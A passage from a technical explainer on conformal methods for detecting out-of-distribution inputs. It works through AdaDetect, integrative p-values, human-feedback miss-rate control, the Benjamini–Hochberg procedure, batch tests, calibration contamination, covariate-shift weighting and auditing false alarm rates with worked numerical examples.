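4. Score every input in the mixture by the classifier's estimated probability that it belongs to the mixture.
5. Rank each batch input among the calibration scores to obtain its conformal p-value.

Outliers occur only in the mixture, so a good classifier gives them high scores. In-distribution inputs occur in both classes and are hard to tell apart. The classifier is trained on the calibration images, which would normally invalidate the p-values. They remain valid here because training uses the in-distribution inputs in the batch in exactly the same way. Shuffling the mixture must not change the trained classifier, and any classifier that meets this condition gives valid p-values, even if it is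 a poor one.

Marandon and colleagues prove that the ideal classifier for this task ranks inputs by the ratio of the outliers' average density to the density of P. This ranking gives the highest possible power, even if most of the mixture is in-distribution. The impossibility results don't apply because they assume the detector has no information about Q.

The AdaDetect experiments used six datasets, with 5,000 in-distribution examples and batches of 1,000 inputs, of which 100 were outliers. The target false discovery rate was 10%, and every method kept to it. The table shows the average share of outliers caught over 100 runs. The one-class scores were trained only on in-distribution data and used with ordinary split conformal p-values.

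| Dataset | Best one-class score | AdaDetect, random forest | Best AdaDetect version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle sensors | 45% | 99% | 99% |
| Credit card fraud | 39% | 85% | 85% |
| Network intrusions | 56% | 99% | 99% |
| Mammography | 5% | 48% | 48% |
| Musk molecules | 0% | 4% | 40% (support vector machine) |
| Handwritten 9s among 4s | 3% | 3% | 93% (convolutional network) |

The gains are very large, but they depend on the classifier. On the handwritten digits, the random forest did no better than the best one-class score, while a convolutional network caught 93% of the outliers. A one-class score built on the same kind of network caught only 3%, so most of the gain came from using the batch. The figures in the right-hand column are optimistic, because an owner without labels can't tell which version caught the most outliers.

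Marandon and colleagues propose a way to choose the detector's settings. The owner splits the training part again to do a trial run of the whole procedure, then keeps the settings that raise the most alarms in it. The guarantee still holds because the trial run also treats the calibration images and the batch alike. For neural networks, this raised the share of outliers caught from 52% to 74% on network intrusions and from 76% to 84% on the shuttle data, but lowered it from 80% to 76% on credit card fraud.

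AdaDetect works less well when outliers are rare. Its calibration set needs more than m/(αM) examples, where m is the batch size, α the target false discovery rate and M the number of alarms the owner can count on. For a batch of 1,000 and a target of 10%, that means more than 200 examples if there will be at least 50 alarms, but more than 10,000 if there may be only one. The classifier also can't learn much from a handful of outliers, especially if they have nothing in common. AdaDetect also needs a batch, so it can't be used in a system that has to decide about each input as it arrives.

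### Using labelled outliers with integrative p-values

Some owners already have a few confirmed outliers, such as a bank's records of past fraud or a hospital's scans of rare tumours. The obvious way to use these outliers is to train a classifier to separate them from in-distribution examples and then calibrate its output as usual, which keeps the p-values valid.

Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022), in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers*, found that training a two-class model with labelled outliers can give the test less power than ignoring those outliers. A one-class model, trained only on in-distribution data, sometimes separates outliers better. This is most likely when the data have many dimensions and there are few labelled outliers compared with in-distribution examples.

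Integrative p-values combine in-distribution data with known outliers. In the simplest version, one model is trained on each, and both models give the new input a preliminary p-value. The method then uses the outlier model's p-value to adjust the in-distribution model's, so that an input counts as more suspicious if it resembles past outliers. Both p-values come from the same input and are dependent, so the method needs a special calibration step to make the adjusted p-value valid.

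The same calibration lets the method pick the most promising model from any collection of one-class and two-class models. Liang and colleagues show that the informal alternative of trying several models and keeping the one that finds the most outliers produces far too many false alarms. A version based on cross-validation doesn't require setting aside a calibration set, but it needs more computation.

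Experiments on images compared integrative p-values with two hypothetical methods. One always used the one-class model that turned out to have the highest power over 100 experiments, and the other did the same with two-class models. Integrative p-values often came close to the better of the two and sometimes beat both. It has also been proved that integrative p-values can increase power when the labelled outliers are informative enough. If future outliers look nothing like past ones, the false alarm guarantee still holds, but the extra power may disappear.

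### Limiting the miss rate with human feedback

Full-conformal detection, AdaDetect and integrative p-values can all raise power, but none guarantees a minimum power. Limiting the miss rate requires labelled outliers from Q, the distribution of outliers met in use. The owner can then set the detector's threshold using these outliers instead of in-distribution data. If 59 labelled outliers are drawn independently from Q, a detector that flags everything scoring at or above the lowest of their scores misses at most 5% of outliers, with 95% confidence.

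In the running example, this detector would have a high false alarm rate, flagging an average of 61% of in-distribution images. With 1,000 labelled outliers, the owner could use the 39th lowest score instead, and the rate would fall to about 41%. If the owner knew Q exactly, the rate would still be 36%, at a threshold of 0.355.

Vishwakarma and colleagues collect outliers during deployment, because those collected beforehand may not resemble the ones that arrive later. Their system starts by flagging every input and sending it to a person, who labels it as in-distribution or an outlier. As labels accumulate, the system raises the threshold. It still sends each unflagged input to a person with a small probability p, because otherwise nobody would find the outliers it accepts. When the system estimates the miss rate, it counts each outlier found this way 1/p times to account for those nobody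 checked.

At each step, the system uses the highest threshold that satisfies:

estimated miss rate + margin ≤ α

Here, α is the highest miss rate that the owner will tolerate. The margin has to cover every threshold and every moment at once, since the system keeps adjusting the threshold in response to the labels. While the system is still flagging everything, the margin in their theorem is:

margin = √( (3/N) × [2 ln ln(3N/2) + ln(4L/δ)] )

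N is the number of outliers labelled so far, L is the number of candidate thresholds, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With 1,000 candidate thresholds and 95% confidence, the margin falls to 5% only after about 19,000 labelled outliers. If one input in five is an outlier, people would have to label about 95,000 inputs before the system could accept any without review. The simpler method can work with 59 outliers only because the owner sets the threshold once, by a rule fixed in advance.

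Once the threshold settles near its ideal value of 0.355, people in the running example would still review 36% of in-distribution images and 95% of outliers, or about 48% of all inputs if a fifth are outliers. This may be acceptable for brain scans, the example Vishwakarma and colleagues use, because a missed outlier could mean a wrong diagnosis.

ASAT (Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reduces this workload by improving the score as well. Each time it collects enough new outliers, it trains a new score to separate them from the in-distribution data, then finds a safe threshold for that score. If the new score raised the average for outliers from 2 to 3 in the running example, keeping the miss rate at 5% would cause false alarms on 9% of in-distribution images instead of 36%. Yamada and colleagues report that ASAT accepted more in-distribution inputs than existing methods on OpenOOD benchmarks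 while still controlling the miss rate.

The proof covers a more cautious version of ASAT, which estimates the miss rate only from labels collected after training the current score. The standard version also reuses the outliers that the score was trained on, which can make the miss rate look too low, just as calibrating on training images can make the false alarm rate look too low.

Both guarantees assume that Q stays the same. If a new kind of outlier appears, the miss rate can exceed the limit until people have labelled enough examples of it. Neither method limits false alarms, which depend on how well the score separates the two groups. In the running example, outlier scores would have to average at least 3.29 for both error rates to be 5% or lower.

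## False alarms over many inputs

A false alarm rate that sounds low for one input can produce mostly false alarms over many. Suppose the owner's classifier processes 10,000 images, of which 1% are outliers. With the threshold at 1.645, the detector catches about 64 of the 100 outliers and also flags 495 of the 9,900 in-distribution images. The false alarm rate is 5%, as intended, but 89% of the alarms are false. If π is the share of outliers among the inputs, then:

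share of alarms that are false ≈ (1 − π)α / ((1 − π)α + π × power)

A better score alone can't solve this. Even a detector that caught all 100 outliers would raise 495 false alarms at a 5% rate. The table shows the results at stricter rates for two scores of different quality.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms, outliers average 2 | Share false | True alarms, outliers average 4 | Share false |
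|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 495 | 64 | 89% | 99 | 83% |
| 1% | 99 | 37 | 73% | 95 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 14 | 42% | 82 | 11% |

The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false, with the share counted as zero when there are no alarms. Bates and colleagues give the example of a bank whose staff must review every flagged transaction and perhaps call the customer. The bank cares about how many of those reviews are wasted.

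To keep false alarms at 10% of all alarms in the running example, the threshold would need to be about 4.1, and the detector would catch fewer than two of the 100 outliers. If the outliers' scores averaged 4, a threshold of 3.12 would catch 81 of them, with nine false alarms. The owner can't calculate either threshold in advance because both depend on π and the power, but the batch of 10,000 scores contains some information about these two quantities.

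### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses that information to choose a cut-off. Magesh and colleagues applied similar cut-offs to several scores of one input, but here each p-value belongs to a different input. For m inputs and a target false discovery rate α:

1. Compute a conformal p-value for each input.
2. Sort the p-values into increasing order, p₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍ₘ₎.
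3. Find the largest k for which p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα/m.
4. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

For example, take ten inputs, a target of 20%, and p-values of 0.5%, 3%, 7%, 7.5%, 22% and five above 30%. The cut-offs are 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 10%, up to 20%. The third p-value is above its cut-off, but the fourth is below its own, so the procedure flags the first four inputs.

The procedure sets its cut-off by estimating the share of alarms that are false. If the detector flags every p-value of t or less in a batch of m inputs, it raises at most about mt false alarms on average. If it raises k alarms in total, the estimated false share is mt/k, and the procedure uses the largest t that keeps this estimate at or below α. A batch with more outliers has more small p-values, so its cut-off is higher.

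### Why sharing a calibration set does no harm

The standard proof for this procedure assumes independent p-values, but p-values computed from the same calibration set are dependent. If the calibration images happen to have low scores, every new image gets a smaller p-value. Bates and colleagues show that, with n calibration images, the correlation between two in-distribution p-values is 1/(n + 2), or about 0.001 for the owner's 1,000 images.

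They also prove a strong form of positive dependence, in which the larger one in-distribution p-value is, the more likely the others are to be large. An older theorem guarantees that the procedure still works under this condition. Intuitively, when an unlucky calibration set gives one in-distribution image a small p-value, it tends to give other images small p-values too. The procedure then raises more alarms, so each false one is a smaller share of the total.

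If no scores tie, a ranking argument like the one for a single input gives the same result:

1. Pick an in-distribution image from the batch and pool its score with the n calibration scores.
2. Recompute every other image's p-value as the fraction of the n + 1 pooled scores at or above its own score, and set the picked image's p-value to zero. Let R′ be the number of alarms the procedure now raises. R′ doesn't depend on which pooled score belongs to the picked image.
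3. Pooling changes the p-values only of images that score higher than the picked one. The procedure flags all of these whenever it flags the picked image. It therefore flags the picked image exactly when that image's original p-value is at most αR′/m, and the total number of alarms is then R′.
4. The picked image is equally likely to have any rank in the pool, so this happens with probability at most αR′/m. A false alarm adds 1/R′ to the false share, so the image's expected contribution is at most α/m.
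5. Adding up the contributions of all m₀ in-distribution images gives:

false discovery rate ≤ α × m₀/m

Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, prove that this is an equality when α(n + 1)/m is a whole number.

The factor m₀/m makes the procedure too strict when outliers are common. Storey's correction estimates this factor from the large p-values, which come mostly from in-distribution inputs:

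estimate of m₀/m = (1 + number of p-values above λ) / (m(1 − λ))

The procedure then divides its target α by the estimate. In the running example, if half of the 10,000 images were outliers, the estimate with λ near 0.5 would be about 52%, which would raise a 10% target to 19%. This correction can fail for positively dependent p-values in general, but Bates and colleagues prove that it is safe for conformal p-values if λ is a multiple of 1/(n + 1).

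Both results are averages over calibration sets. For a guarantee about a single calibration set, the owner can use Bates and colleagues' adjusted p-values, which are valid at every cut-off simultaneously. They compared adjusted p-values, at 90% confidence, with unadjusted ones on real data with 10% outliers, using Storey's correction and a target false discovery rate of 20%. The figures in brackets are the false discovery rates that one calibration set in ten exceeded.

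| Dataset | False discovery rate, ordinary | False discovery rate, adjusted | Power, ordinary | Power, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle sensors | 19.6% (22.8%) | 16.3% (19.8%) | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Credit card fraud | 19.1% (22.8%) | 16.2% (20.2%) | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 20.2% (26.6%) | 5.2% (17.3%) | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 18.7% (28.6%) | 5.6% (17.0%) | 17.6% | 5.9% |

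The adjustment inflates the smallest p-values most, so it costs the most power where the detector finds few outliers.

The ranking argument also requires every calibration image to count equally, but some methods weight the images differently to correct for a known change in the inputs. Lim (2026), in *Almost Controlled*, proves that the false discovery rate of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can then exceed its target. In one example with 80 calibration points, eight inputs and a 10% target, the rate is 11.4%. That example needed extreme weights, the largest 137 times the smallest. Lim also gives a lower target that restores the guarantee.

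*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) recommends a cruder remedy, the harmonic correction, where nobody has proved positive dependence. For 10,000 inputs, the correction divides α by 9.8, so a 10% target becomes about 1%.

### When the calibration set is too small

With 1,000 calibration images, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/1,001. For 10,000 inputs and a 10% target, the cut-off for k alarms is k/100,000, which first reaches 1/1,001 at k = 100. The procedure therefore flags nothing unless about 100 inputs score above every calibration image, or about 200 score above all but at most one, and so on.

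In the running example, about 12 outliers and 10 in-distribution images would score higher than every calibration image, far too few for an alarm. Even if the outliers' scores averaged 4, only about 86 images would score that high, and the procedure would usually flag nothing. With exact p-values, it would flag about 90 images, 81 of them outliers.

Mary and Roquain turn this into a rule of thumb. If k outliers are clear enough to detect, the procedure needs roughly this many calibration examples to perform about as well as it would with exact p-values:

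n ≈ m/(αk)

For the owner's batch, that means 1,000 images if 100 outliers are detectable, 10,000 if ten are, and 100,000 if one is. They also prove that when n is well below m, no procedure can both control the false discovery rate and match the power of exact p-values in every case. One of their applications, a search for faint galaxies, had about 3.3 million candidates and a null sample of about the same size.

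Splitting the batch avoids the limit, but the guarantee then applies to each batch separately. With 100 batches of 100 images, a single image that outscores the calibration set is enough for an alarm. Most batches produce no alarms and count as having a false share of zero. Across all the batches, there would be about 10 false alarms and 12 true ones, so almost half of the reviews would be wasted despite the 10% target in every batch.

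In *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) consider two other remedies, smoothed and randomised p-values, which have the same drawbacks as for a single input. Smoothed p-values have no finite-sample guarantee, and randomised ones make some alarms depend on chance. If 22 images scored higher than everything in the calibration set, the procedure with randomised p-values would flag at least one of them only about 22% of the time.

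### Testing whether a batch contains any outlier

Sometimes the owner only needs to know whether anything is wrong with a batch, for example after a camera replacement. The null hypothesis is then that all m inputs come from P. The Fisher statistic, F, can combine the p-values of all m inputs just as it combines several scores for one input. Fisher's test again compares it with a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. Unlike the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, this test fails when the p-values share a calibration set. The correlation between any two inputs is tiny, but there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and their effects accumulate in the sum. With γ = m/n, the variance of F is about 1 + γ times what the test assumes. Bates and colleagues show that, for large samples, the actual error rate is:

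Pr(Z ≥ z/√(1 + γ))

Here Z is a standard normal variable, and z is 1.645 for a nominal 5% test. With three times as many test inputs as calibration images (γ = 3), the square root is 2, and the test wrongly rejects 20.5% of clean batches on average across calibration sets. This average approaches 50% as γ grows. At γ = 3, one calibration set in ten makes the test wrongly reject at least 71.7% of clean batches.

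The correction moves the critical value further from the mean of F, which is 2m. If c is the ordinary chi-square critical value, the test should reject when:

F ≥ 2m + √(1 + γ) × (c − 2m)

For 1,000 calibration images and 3,000 test inputs, this raises the critical value from about 6,181 to about 6,363. Dividing F by √(1 + γ) instead would halve its mean as well as its standard deviation, and the test would almost never reject. To limit the error rate for 95% of calibration sets, instead of on average, the owner can replace √(1 + γ) with 1 + √γ in a 5% test, which raises the critical value to about 6,495.

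These formulas are approximations for large samples, but simulation can replace them. The joint distribution of in-distribution conformal p-values doesn't depend on P or the score. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) uses this known result for a different purpose. The owner can therefore draw n + m uniform random numbers, treat the first n as calibration scores, compute F for the rest, and repeat this many times. The 95th percentile of the simulated values of F is the critical value.

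The correction fixes the error rate, but a small calibration set still reduces power. For the 10,000 images in the running example, the corrected test would detect the 100 outliers less than a quarter of the time, while Fisher's test with exact p-values would detect them about 94% of the time.

Batch tests work best when outliers arrive together. Bates and colleagues grouped inputs into batches of ten, tested each batch with Fisher's method, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the results. Half the inputs in each contaminated batch were outliers. At a 10% target, the tests detected 96.8% of contaminated batches for handwritten digits and 59.9% for mammography, far more than the share of individual outliers detected at a 20% target. Simes' test remains valid under positive dependence without a correction, but it detected nothing in their simulations because the contaminated batches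 contained many moderately small p-values rather than a few very small ones.

### Bounding the false share in one batch

A false discovery rate of 10% is an average over calibration sets and batches, so the share of false alarms in a particular batch can be higher. The guarantee also no longer holds if the owner raises the target after seeing too few alarms. Song and colleagues address both problems with an upper limit on the actual share of false alarms. The limit holds at every threshold simultaneously, with a chosen probability of 1 − δ over calibration sets and batches.

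They simulate batches of in-distribution p-values and measure how far the fraction at or below t rises above t, relative to √(t(1 − t)). For each simulated batch they record the largest such excess over a range of thresholds, usually from 1% to 99%. The (1 − δ) quantile of these excesses, T, gives the bound:

false share at t ≤ m × (t + T√(t(1 − t))) / number of alarms at t

For t below 1%, the numerator stays at its value for t = 1%. Two refinements tighten the bound. One estimates how many inputs can be in-distribution, and the other uses the fact that raising the threshold can't add more false alarms than total alarms.

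With 1,000 calibration points and 1,000 test inputs, the bound held at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs, against a target of 90%. In an experiment on drug candidates, Song and colleagues imitated an analyst who raises the Benjamini–Hochberg target five percentage points at a time until the procedure selects at least 5% of candidates. The actual share of false selections was often higher than the final target, but overall it stayed below their bound.

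For outlier detection, the method assumes that the calibration scores and the in-distribution test scores are exchangeable and have no ties, but it assumes nothing about the outliers. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose at any one threshold, so an owner who can fix the target in advance may prefer the ordinary procedure.

### Using the time or place of an input

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure treats all inputs alike, but outliers often cluster. Network attacks, for example, may come mostly in certain hours. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, use such patterns to raise power:

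1. Pair each test input with a separate in-distribution example, its mirror, and compute conformal p-values for both.
2. Divide both p-values by a weight, which is larger at times or places where outliers seem more common.
3. For each threshold t, count the pairs in which the test input has the smaller weighted value and that value is at most t. Count the pairs in which the mirror does.
4. Use the largest t that satisfies:

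(1 + mirror count) / test count ≤ α

5. Flag the test inputs counted at that threshold.

An in-distribution input and its mirror are equally likely to have the smaller value, so the mirror count estimates the number of false alarms. The weights can be learned from the batch itself, as long as swapping an input with its mirror doesn't change them. Poor weights make the detector miss more out-of-distribution inputs but don't affect the false alarm guarantee.

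Sun and colleagues tested the method on network traffic grouped by hour, with 1,000 attacks among up to 26,000 normal records. The method found more attacks than AdaDetect with the same type of classifier, especially when attacks were a smaller share of the traffic. But the guarantee requires each in-distribution input to be exchangeable with its mirror even when the time is known. If normal traffic differs between noon and night, mirrors drawn from the whole day don't meet this condition.

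The method also needs as many mirrors as test inputs, so an owner with 1,000 spare images can't use it on a batch of 10,000. If the owner had 10,000 more images, the ordinary procedure would need only about ten extreme inputs to raise an alarm. Whether mirrors are worth using therefore depends on how strongly the outliers cluster.

### Which error to control

A per-input rate is the right target when the harm falls on whoever is wrongly flagged. A bank customer whose payment is wrongly blocked is no better off because the bank's other alarms are correct. Controlling the false discovery rate protects that customer less, because it permits more false alarms when there are more true ones. If half of 10,000 payments were fraudulent and the bank caught them all, a 10% false discovery rate would allow about 556 false alarms, or 11% of honest payments. A per-input rate also lets a system decide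 about each input immediately.

The false discovery rate is more useful when the main concern is the time spent on each alarm, provided that the detector can test inputs in batches and the calibration set is large enough. For inputs that arrive one at a time, Hennhöfer and colleagues suggest online versions of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. An owner who wants to choose the threshold after seeing the alarms needs Song and colleagues' bound instead.

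A batch test makes sense when the response, such as inspecting a camera or stopping a data feed, would apply to the whole batch. It can detect a shift too small to show in any single image, but it can't identify which images to remove.

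## When the guarantee stops holding and how to check it

The limit on the false alarm rate assumes that calibration images and new in-distribution images are exchangeable. When they are not, the detector still produces p-values that look normal, but the actual rate may be above or below the target, depending on how the assumption fails.

### Outliers in the calibration set

The owner's 1,000 held-out images may include a few that the detector should flag. Suppose 30 of them are outliers, with scores averaging 2 as in the running example. Many of the 30 rank near the top, so the threshold, which is the 50th highest score, rises from about 1.645 to about 1.83. The false alarm rate falls from 5% to 3.4%, and the power falls from 64% to 57%. Contamination reduces power more at stricter targets, because outliers make up a larger share of the highest scores. At a 1% target, the false alarm rate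 falls to 0.3% and the power falls from 37% to 23%.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a bound for this case. With n₀ in-distribution examples and n₁ outliers in the calibration set:

false alarm rate ≤ α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (h − α)

Here, h is the expected share of the calibration outliers that score above the threshold. The test is conservative whenever h exceeds α, as it should with any reasonable score. If the outliers score low instead, the bound rises slightly above α, to 5.15% if none of the 30 score above the threshold.

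*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* also concludes that contamination usually reduces power and leaves the error control intact. It notes exceptions when the outliers score low or when outliers also contaminate the data used to train the score. Training on outliers can make them score as normal. But if the score is fixed before calibration, the bound still keeps any excess in the false alarm rate small.

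Deleting the highest-scoring calibration images is worse than leaving them in. If all 1,000 images were clean and the owner deleted the top 30 on suspicion, the threshold would drop to the 78th highest of the original scores, and the false alarm rate would rise to 7.8%.

Bashari and colleagues instead have a person label the highest-scoring calibration examples, then remove only the confirmed outliers. In the running example, labelling the top 50 images would find about 17 of the 30 outliers, and removing them would bring the false alarm rate back to about 4.9%.

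They tested this with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set and six kinds of outliers, using 3,000 calibration images and 50 labels. The table gives averages for a 1% target false alarm rate. Power is relative to using the calibration set unchanged.

| Treatment of the calibration set | False alarm rate, 3% outliers | Relative power | False alarm rate, 5% outliers | Relative power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
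| None | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Delete the highest scores unlabelled | 2.7% | 2.79 | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Label the 50 highest scores | 1.0% | 1.52 | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| Label 50 random images, discard the rest | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Remove every outlier (not feasible) | 1.0% | 1.55 | 0.9% | 1.96 |

Deleting images without labelling them pushed the false alarm rate above the 1% target, even though the researchers deleted exactly as many images as there were outliers. A detector calibrated on the small clean set could never raise an alarm, because 50 images are too few for a 1% target. Labelling the top 50 images recovered nearly all the lost detection power at 3% contamination and most of it at 5%.

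The proof for this method shows that the false alarm rate exceeds α by at most about 1/n₀ if the remaining outliers tend to score high. The proof covers up to α(n + 1) labels, which is 30 in this experiment, but the false alarm rate also stayed within the target with 50 labels.

### Harmless drift and weighted p-values

Normal inputs can also change after calibration. Suppose 900 of the owner's calibration images show daytime scenes and 100 show night scenes. Day scores average 0 and night scores average 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. A 5% target gives a threshold of about 2.02. If winter brings equal numbers of day and night images, the detector flags 16% of them, although the classifier may label them as accurately as before. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which covers only inputs drawn from P, because the new mixture is no longer P. But whoever reviews the alarms will regard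 them as false.

This is an example of covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but what counts as normal for each kind of input does not. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, correct for it by giving each calibration example a weight. The weight is the density ratio:

w(x) = density of x among normal inputs in use / density of x among calibration inputs

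For a new input x with score s, the weighted p-value is:

p = (w(x) + Σᵢ w(xᵢ) × 1{sᵢ ≥ s}) / (w(x) + Σᵢ w(xᵢ))

The indicator 1{sᵢ ≥ s} equals 1 if the calibration score sᵢ is at least s and 0 otherwise. If every weight is 1, the formula gives the ordinary conformal p-value. The weights change the null hypothesis, which is now that the input comes from the new distribution of normal inputs (*ConfHit*, 2026).

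In the example, each night image has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each day image a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The threshold rises to about 2.8, and the overall false alarm rate returns to 5%.

Unequal weights make the calibration set less informative. Hennhöfer and Preisach measure this with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The owner's 1,000 images are now worth about 360. The smallest possible p-value for a night image rises from 0.1% to 5/1,005, or 0.5%.

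The owner also has to know the density ratio. Hennhöfer and Preisach estimate it by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from recent inputs. If the classifier gives input x a probability c(x) of being recent, the weight is:

w(x) = c(x)/(1 − c(x)) × (number of calibration inputs)/(number of recent inputs)

They then clip the most extreme weights, because the recent inputs may include outliers, which the classifier can easily recognise as recent. Such an outlier gets a large weight, which is included in the numerator of its own p-value. If its weight is 100 and the calibration weights total 1,000, its p-value cannot fall below 9%.

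In their test on a small breast cancer dataset, weighting the p-values reduced power from 28% to zero at a 10% target for the false discovery rate. They had split the data at random, so there was no drift among normal examples for the weights to correct.

Weighting also loses its exact guarantee when the ratio is estimated, and Hennhöfer and colleagues stress that it cannot correct for regions with no calibration examples. If the calibration set had no night images, the owner would have to collect some.

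*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows how to check the weights with a small labelled sample from current use. For outlier detection, the sample would be recent inputs that a person has confirmed as normal. The check measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of these inputs' scores and that of the weighted calibration scores. A gap too large to be chance means either that the weights are wrong or that something other than the mix of inputs has changed. *WATCH* (2025) points out that extreme weighted p-values have the same two possible explanations.

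### Near-duplicate calibration examples

A thousand frames of video contain much less information than a thousand unrelated photographs. Suppose the owner's calibration set has 40 clips of 25 frames each, and frames from the same clip have almost identical scores. The 50th highest score then comes from the second-highest-scoring clip, and the false alarm rate on new clips varies as if the owner had only 40 images. One calibration set in twenty gives a rate above 11%, compared with 6.2% for 1,000 independent images.

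Survey statisticians use a standard approximation for such clusters. If each cluster has m examples, and ρ is the correlation between two of them in whether they exceed the threshold, then:

effective number ≈ n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 25 frames per clip and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 frames are worth about 77.

Duplicates can also raise the average false alarm rate. With 25 clips of 40 near-identical frames each, the 50th-highest frame score comes from the second-highest-scoring clip, so the average rate is 2/26, or 7.7%. The rate rises because a frame from a new clip is not exchangeable with the calibration frames, even though frames within a clip are exchangeable with one another.

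Calibrating on one randomly chosen frame per clip restores the marginal guarantee if the clips are exchangeable with those encountered in use. The owner should also split the data by clip so that the training set doesn't contain near-copies of calibration frames. Such copies can lower the calibration frames' scores, much as reusing training images does. A more precise threshold requires more clips, because extra frames from the same clips add little information.

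### Groups with different false alarm rates

Before winter, the detector in the day and night example meets its 5% target overall, but it flags 30% of night images and only 2.2% of day images. Night images are 10% of the total, so they contribute 3 percentage points to the overall rate and day images the other 2. Weighting for the winter mixture doesn't remove the imbalance. At the threshold of 2.8, the detector flags about 9.7% of night images and 0.3% of day images.

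The owner can instead rank each new image only among calibration images from its own group. If the images within each group are exchangeable, the 5% limit then holds for day and night separately. It also still holds when the proportions of the groups change, without any weights.

Equal false alarm rates can come with very unequal detection rates. If outliers score 2 on average at any time of day, the single threshold of 2.02 catches 49% of them both by day and at night. Separate thresholds would catch 64% by day (threshold 1.645) and 13% at night (threshold 3.145). Improving both error rates at night requires a better score for night images.

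Each group needs its own calibration set. The owner's 100 night images are enough for the 5% marginal guarantee, but the actual false alarm rate at night could easily be anywhere from 2% to 9%. A guarantee with 95% confidence needs at least 59 images per group. For 95% confidence across ten groups at once, allowing each group a 0.5% chance of failure raises the minimum to 104. Getting 104 images of a group that makes up 1% of inputs would take about 10,400 randomly collected images, unless the owner can collect images from that group directly.

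Groups must be defined by information available for every new input, such as the time or the camera. Testing by predicted class can add false alarms when the prediction is wrong. If an input belongs to several groups, the detector can use the largest of their p-values, as it can with classes.

### Localised p-values

Hour of the day and brightness have no natural group boundaries. For such variables, localised p-values give more weight to calibration examples whose values are close to the new input's. But the weights reduce the effective sample size, and simply ranking the new input among its weighted neighbours doesn't give a valid p-value for a finite sample.

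Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, restore validity with another round of ranking. Let x be the variable used for localisation and K(xᵢ, x) a weight that shrinks as xᵢ moves away from x. The local rank of a score s at x is:

F(s, x) = Σᵢ K(xᵢ, x) × 1{sᵢ ≤ s} / Σᵢ K(xᵢ, x)

The sums include the calibration examples and the new input. The method computes F for each of these, then ranks the new input's F among those of the calibration examples to get an ordinary conformal p-value. The formula treats the new input and the calibration examples alike, so the p-value is valid if they are exchangeable.

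To make F more accurate, Wu and colleagues also add the rest of the unlabelled test batch to the sums. They give these inputs less weight and use an estimated density ratio to allow for outliers among them. The table shows power at a target false discovery rate of 20%. The residual score measures how far a value lies from its prediction, and the quantile score measures how far it lies outside a predicted range.

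| Data and localising variable | Score | Ordinary p-value | Earlier localised p-value | New localised p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, type of neighbourhood | residual | 56.5% | 61.5% | 79.2% |
| House prices, type of neighbourhood | quantile | 52.9% | 52.0% | 64.2% |
| Bicycle rentals, hour of day | residual | 25.8% | 39.3% | 57.3% |
| Bicycle rentals, hour of day | quantile | 38.3% | 38.8% | 50.2% |

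The house price test gave localised methods an advantage, because the researchers defined outliers as the highest-scoring 10% within each type of neighbourhood. On the bicycle data, the earlier localised method had false discovery rates of 23.8% and 20.9%, above the target. Wu and colleagues attribute the excess to dependence over time. The new method stayed below 17% on the same data, but its proof doesn't cover such dependence.

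The new method guarantees only the overall false alarm rate. It should make the rates at noon and midnight more alike, but an owner who needs a firm limit for night images still has to calibrate on them separately.

### Auditing the false alarm rate

An owner who suspects any of these problems can measure the false alarm rate directly on fresh inputs:

1. Choose recent inputs at random, without looking at their scores, and take no more than one from each clip or scene.
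2. Have a person identify and remove the outliers without seeing the detector's decisions.
3. Count the alarms among the remaining inputs.
4. Compare the count with the number expected at the target rate.

If labelling is expensive, the person can check only the flagged inputs. Dividing the confirmed false alarms by the total number of inputs gives a minimum estimate of the false alarm rate, because some of the unchecked inputs may be outliers.

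Suppose the audit covers 500 in-distribution images and finds 40 alarms. A 5% rate would give 25 on average. The binomial test asks how often a detector with a true rate of exactly 5% would do this badly:

Pr(Binomial(500, 0.05) ≥ 40) = 0.27%

The detector's current false alarm rate is therefore very probably above 5%. The estimate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 11%.

But the rate, which follows a Beta(50, 951) distribution across calibration sets, may have been too high from the start. Averaging the binomial probabilities over this distribution gives the beta-binomial distribution for the number of alarms A:

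Pr(A = a) = C(500, a) × B(50 + a, 1,451 − a) / B(50, 951)

Here, B is the beta function. The expected number of alarms is still about 25, but the standard deviation rises from 4.9 to 6.0, and the probability of 40 or more alarms is now 1.2%. Bad luck in calibration is therefore unlikely to explain the alarms, though it is more plausible than the binomial test might suggest. With only 100 calibration images, 40 or more alarms would occur more than one time in ten even if nothing had changed.

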